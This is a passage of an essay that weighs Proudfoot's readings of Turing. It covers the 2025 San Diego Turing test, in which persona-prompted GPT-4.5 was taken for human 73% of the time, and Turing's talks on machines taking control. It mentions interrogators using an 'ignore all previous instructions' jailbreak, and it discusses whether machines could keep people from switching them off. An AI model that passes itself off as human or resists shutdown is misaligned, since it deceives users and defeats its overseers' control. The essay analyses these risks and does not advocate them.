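Two months later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, got a very different result in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. The interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. Both contestants tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2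 minutes.

The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which Jones and Bergen included to check that interrogators could detect a weak opponent. In a basic prompt, they told all three language models that they were about to take a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them recent news and details of the game. In some games, the researchers also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't pretend to know much. The software delayed each reply to mimic reading, thinking and typing.

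The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

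GPT-4.5 without the persona is almost exactly like the invented machine, and would pass under the 30% rule but fail under the chance rule. ELIZA came within three points of 30% among the Prolific workers, which is a good reason not to use the 30% rule. With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than chance in both groups.

Jones and Bergen describe the logic of the test as one of indistinguishability, but interrogators who could not tell the contestants apart would have been right about half the time. These interrogators took the machine for the human 73% of the time, so they noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. A general habit of humanising can't explain this, since it would apply to the person as well.

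It is harder to say why Canterbury and San Diego got such different results. The models, instructions, participants and time allowed all differed. The persona clearly mattered, since it doubled GPT-4.5's score, and the lack of a time limit at Canterbury may have mattered too. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three language models at San Diego, fooled a fifth of its interrogators in five minutes, far more than GPT-4-Turbo did with no limit.

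### Whether GPT-4.5 met Turing's criterion

Proudfoot does not seem to have published a reply to Jones and Bergen. Their experiment easily satisfies some clauses of her formulation of Turing's criterion.

GPT-4.5 was a real system that answered in real time, so it satisfies the clause about the actual world. Jones and Bergen call the objection that the people who wrote the persona deserve the credit "a distinction without a difference". Proudfoot has no reason to disagree, because the criterion doesn't depend on where a machine's abilities come from.

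The interrogators were average in Proudfoot's sense, which excludes only experts on machines. The participants' knowledge of language models and use of chatbots made no consistent difference to their accuracy.

Whether the game was unrestricted is less clear. Interrogators could raise any subject, which is what Proudfoot means by the word. But they had only five minutes, and eight messages leave little room for the questioning she relies on to expose simple programs. She could fairly say that the five minutes comes from Turing's forecast and not from his rules. However, her encyclopedia entry says that Turing set no duration, so a five-minute game doesn't break his rules. She would have to object instead that five minutes is too short to be a normal condition for judging intelligence, and then say how long is enough.

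Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the contestant to ignore all previous instructions. Proudfoot says in her entry that Turing's test disallows the trick questions computer scientists use to unmask chatbots. If that rule covers jailbreaks, enforcing it would have removed one of the interrogators' best methods, and GPT-4.5 might have scored even higher.

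She could also say that the deterrent was missing. Nobody offered the participants a reward for being right, and they had little reason to be embarrassed by a wrong answer when playing online with strangers. Jones and Bergen suggest that incentives might make interrogators more discriminating.

Her most natural objection is to the words "appears intelligent". Jones and Bergen concede that the test measures humanlikeness and doesn't directly test intelligence. The interrogators' reasons for their choices also don't sound like responses to intelligence. They most often cited linguistic style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%), and some chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. One of the reasons that best predicted a correct answer was that the human lacked some piece of knowledge.

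But Proudfoot can't easily use this evidence, because her definition of the phrase depends only on how often interrogators take the machine for the human, not on their reasons. Under that definition, using a teenager's slang and leaving out full stops is as valid a way to pass as any other. She would need a different test to require that interrogators be impressed by a contestant's intelligence.

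The remaining objection is that Jones and Bergen did not run the man-imitates-woman game, which is Proudfoot's benchmark, so by her rule their result has no score yet. This is her strongest argument, because it rests on Turing's own question and she held her own experiment to the same standard, but it may not hold for long. GPT-4.5's 73% is already well above the 57% that men achieved at Canterbury, although the Canterbury games had different participants and no time limit. Much stronger models have also replaced those used in both experiments. Somebody could repeat the San Diego games with a current model and no time limit, and have the same participants play the man-imitates-woman game. If the machine then did as well as the men, Proudfoot would have to accept that it thinks or give up the criterion.

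## Turing on machines taking control, and Proudfoot on fear of AI

In two talks in or around 1951, Turing considered what might happen if machines learned to think and then became better at it than we are. Proudfoot has argued in several articles that Turing was largely making fun of people who worried about this. Writers, including Proudfoot, often conflate the two talks, so this section discusses them separately.

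### The two talks

Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast by the BBC on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July, mostly defends the view that a digital computer could appropriately be called a brain. Near the end, Turing turns from the "rational arguments" to the "irrational" ones. He says many people are against the idea of a thinking machine simply because they don't like it, and he can see why they find it unpleasant. Such a machine might turn out to be cleverer than its makers, "and then where should we be?" We might manage to keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but we would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He adds that we face a similar danger and humiliation from the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us.

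Turing gave the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. He assumes "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines are possible and asks what would follow. He expects intellectuals to resist for fear of losing their jobs, but thinks they would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Turing concludes that sooner or later we should "expect the machines to take control", and he refers his listeners to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

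*Erewhon* is a satirical novel from 1872 that Turing had been fond of since his teens. One part, "The Book of the Machines", describes machines as a kind of species that is evolving and may overtake us, and calls for an immediate stop to mechanical progress.

### The newspapers and the "electronic brain"

By 1951 the British public had been reading about such things for five years. Mountbatten announced the "electronic brain" on 31 October 1946, speaking as president of the British Institution of Radio Engineers. The team working on Turing's computer, the ACE, had briefed him. He promised machines that would exercise choice and judgement, and "a revolution of the mind".

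Proudfoot, drawing on her work with Copeland, describes how the press responded. A writer in *The Evening Telegraph and Post* imagined "an aristocracy of super-minds" reducing everyone else to "moronic button-pushers, lever-pullers, and dial-watchers". *The Motherwell Times* said that humans might perish as "victims of their own brain products". In Switzerland, *Die Tat* printed a forecast of the end of the world, and *La Sentinelle* raised the hope of solving international conflicts "in an instant". Scientists were also divided. Maurice Wilkes predicted that his EDSAC computer might even solve philosophical problems too complicated for the human mind. Hartree said that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism".

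The argument resumed in June 1949, when Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture, "The Mind of Mechanical Man". Jefferson wanted a machine to write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and he didn't believe that one ever would. When *The Times* asked Turing for a reply, he said he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He included writing sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair, since "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine". A Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, then wrote to the paper to urge responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. Trethowan warned that even materialists might have to guard against hostile machines, as Butler's Erewhonians did.

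Proudfoot draws the lesson that people have panicked about AI before, which is a useful correction for anyone who thinks the worry began in Silicon Valley. But a false alarm about a valve computer is poor evidence about a different machine seventy years later, and some of the people who were frightened in 1946 may have feared a real danger that had not yet arrived.

### Turing as a satirist

In 2014 Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two physicists wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. Soon afterwards Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI. Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, replied that history was repeating itself and that Turing had responded to the first panic with "gentle mockery". She acknowledged that his humour had "a serious edge", and thought he seemed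 almost to welcome a humiliating lesson for the human race.

Proudfoot went further in a 2018 post for Oxford University Press, *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, where she describes Turing as satirising both utopians and dystopians. She reads his remark about sonnets as making fun of the utopians, and his remarks about machines sharpening their wits and about the pig and the rat as making fun of the dystopians. She says he signalled his irony by citing *Erewhon*. She accepts that worries about AI weapons are "real and pressing", but otherwise thinks the time to plan for dystopia or utopia "is far off, if it ever comes at all".

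Turing's remarks on thinking machines include obvious jokes. In 1950, for example, he suggested that people who found such machines too dreadful to believe in might seek consolation in the transmigration of souls. Copeland, in his 2004 edition of Turing's papers, dismissed the passages about machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff".

But Proudfoot's evidence for irony is weaker than it looks. Turing mentions Butler's *Erewhon* in the other talk, not the one with the pig and the rat, so the reference can't be a signal about how to take the pig and the rat. It might still be a clue to his tone in the talk where it appears, but even there it is hard to interpret, because critics disagree about what Butler was satirising. Proudfoot thinks he was ridiculing opponents of the machine age, while others see a satire on Darwin's theory of evolution.

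The sonnet remark isn't good evidence of satire against utopians either, because Turing was answering Jefferson, who doubted what machines could do. Proudfoot's 2015 essay also misapplies one of Turing's sentences. She writes that if runaway AI comes, we should, in Turing's words, "feel greatly humbled". Turing said this about machines we had managed to keep under control. He thought losing our place as the cleverest species would humble us even if we could still switch the machines off.

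### What comes after the pig and the rat

The next sentences of *Can Digital Computers Think?* are the best test of the satirical reading. Turing says that hardly anyone disputes that pigs or rats could in theory overtake us, but we have lived with them for so long, without their becoming much cleverer, that we have stopped worrying. We feel that if it happens at all, it will take several million years. He says, however, that "this new danger is much closer", and that if it comes, it will almost certainly come within the next millennium. He calls it "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

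The pig and the rat are funny, but Turing also uses them as examples of a danger we can safely ignore, in contrast to the danger from machines. He had made the same comparison in his 1948 report, without pigs, rats or any obvious joke. There he wrote that the prospect of another animal species superseding us was "almost as disagreeable" as that of intelligent machines, and that its theoretical possibility was indisputable.

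In 2015 Proudfoot quoted both halves of Turing's phrase about remoteness, but in 2018 she quoted only the word "remote", to support the claim that planning was premature. Neither article includes his sentence about the danger being much closer, or the one about anxiety. Turing went on to say that speakers on this subject customarily offer "a grain of comfort", by naming some human characteristic that no machine could imitate, and that he could not offer any. A reader of the 2018 post would suppose instead that he was reassuring people.

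Proudfoot can point out that Turing called this whole group of arguments irrational, but he was talking about arguments *against the possibility* of thinking machines. The irrational step is to conclude that machines can't think because it would be horrible if they did. Turing was mocking people who refused to believe in superior machines. Hawking, Musk and Russell do believe in them, too readily in Proudfoot's view, so even if they are wrong, they are not making the mistake he mocked.

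Gonçalves, who disagreed with Proudfoot about the emotional concept, also disagrees with her about whom Turing was satirizing. He thinks the satire was aimed at intellectuals protecting their status. Turing had told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that the "masters" who programmed computers might refuse to let machines take over their work, and would defend themselves with "well chosen gibberish". On this view, Turing sincerely believed that machines would outdo such people, and rather looked forward to it. This fits the second talk very well, since it describes intellectuals afraid for their jobs. It fits the first less well, because Turing says there that we would feel humbled "as a species", which includes people who never had any status to protect.

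Other writers take Turing at his word. In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Eden, James Moor (who reads the imitation game inductively) and their colleagues quote his sentence about machines taking control as an observation, and add that the consequences could be dire. They leave out that Turing was reasoning from an assumption he made for the sake of argument. The omission matters less because he said elsewhere that he expected the assumption to come true.

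Turing probably meant what he said about machines overtaking us, and enjoyed saying it. He did not follow it with a plan or a plea to stop. He ended *Can Digital Computers Think?* by saying that the attempt to make a thinking machine would help us find out how we think. So people who cite him as an early campaigner for AI safety also claim too much.

### Immortality by computer

Proudfoot's arguments against utopians are better, and they don't depend on Turing. She made most of them in 2012, when several writers were promising that people would soon live for ever as software. The best known, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expected a "Singularity" in about 2045, a burst of technological change so fast that it would break with all earlier human history. Scanners would read the program of your mind, and a computer would run it after your body died.

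Proudfoot and Copeland (2012), in *AI's New Promise*, first object that nobody knows what in the brain to scan. It might be neurons, molecules or something smaller, and a perfect picture of a brain would not show which details mattered. We also don't know whether the brain works by computations that an ordinary computer could carry out. Even if all this worked, it still isn't clear that the resulting mind would be *you*.

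They illustrate this with what philosophers call the duplication problem. Suppose the company starts your simulation too early, while you are still alive and can phone to complain. The simulation can't be you, since you are the one making the call. It is then hard to see why it would have been you if the company had waited until you died. Or suppose the company starts two copies by mistake, and a year later one is selling life insurance in Slough and the other is a famous astrologer in Pondicherry. Both have equally good claims to be you, but they can't both be you because they are different people. Strictly banning second copies would not help, because the problem arises even if a second copy is merely possible.

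Proudfoot and Copeland don't think this settles the matter. They suggest that the statement "that upload is you" may be neither definitely true nor definitely false, and they look for a version of this idea that still allows for survival.

In "Software Immortals", her chapter in a book edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, Proudfoot adds that this movement closely resembles a religion. She calls it "techno-supernaturalism". Its believers expect bliss, transcendence and the resurrection of the dead, and vast artificial minds take the place of God. The physicist Frank Tipler claims that a simulated body would count as real because it would be real to the person who had it. Proudfoot replies that this assumes the simulation contains a person, which is the point in dispute.

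That reply is good. The comparison with religion is less damaging, since a prediction can resemble a religious hope and still come true. Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, answered in the same book that her distinctions were "analytic nitpicking" that practitioners don't care about. This seems wrong, at least about the duplication problem, because anyone about to pay for an upload has a practical interest in whether they will survive it.

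None of this bears on whether machines might take control, because they could do so without anyone's mind moving into a computer. Proudfoot and Copeland nevertheless pair the two possibilities, writing of surpassing bliss or extinction that "it's a case of picking your fantasy". They had given detailed reasons to doubt the bliss but hardly any to doubt the extinction.

### The hundred-year forecast

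The 2018 post does give a reason, which is that the machines are a long way off. Turing said in the 1952 discussion with Braithwaite that it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed his test. Proudfoot wrote that, given the progress in AI since then, there was "no reason to doubt his predictions".

But Turing made more than one forecast. In May 1951, eight months before he gave the figure of 100 years, he thought it would probably be "extremely difficult to guess" by the end of the century whether a man or a machine was answering typed questions. Proudfoot chose the later, more cautious forecast and didn't mention the earlier one.

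Both forecasts now look wrong, one too early and the other too late. No such machine existed by 2000. In 2025, 73 years after the broadcast, interrogators in San Diego took GPT-4.5 for the human more often than they chose the real person. It would be strange to keep saying that there is *no reason to doubt* the later forecast, although the result still lacks Proudfoot's benchmark and she could insist that nobody has yet shown a machine passing. Kurzweil, whose timetable she had criticised in "Software Immortals", predicted that machines would pass by 2029, and his date now looks like a much better guess.

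Her confidence was easier to understand in 2018, when no program could keep up an open-ended conversation for long. She does not seem to have returned to the forecast since. At the end of 2026, AI systems do a good deal of skilled intellectual work, and the companies that build them plan for the possibility of losing control of them. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They may be mistaken, or may like people to think their products are powerful, but Proudfoot can no longer attribute the worry to celebrities and horror stories.

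Passing the test does not by itself give a machine control of anything. The machine would also need to act in the world, pursue aims that we don't share, and keep us from stopping it. Proudfoot finds "a good pinch" of common sense in Turing's joke about switching off the power. Turing's nephew argues in Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* that switching off the power no longer works, because computers now run on networks that can't be shut down at a single point. He exaggerates when he says that such a machine will have "escaped in the instant that it is invented", since a company can still shut down a system that runs only on its own servers. But switching off a machine is harder now than it was when the machine filled one room in Manchester.

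Proudfoot's last argument compares AI with space travel. She says nobody calls today's rockets a catastrophic risk just because future astronauts might bring back incurable diseases from distant solar systems. Yet NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon in case they had brought back something infectious. The chance of infection was tiny, but the precaution was cheap and had to be planned before the capsule landed. Turing expected machines to outstrip us soon after they began to think. If he was right, the time to plan is before one passes his test.
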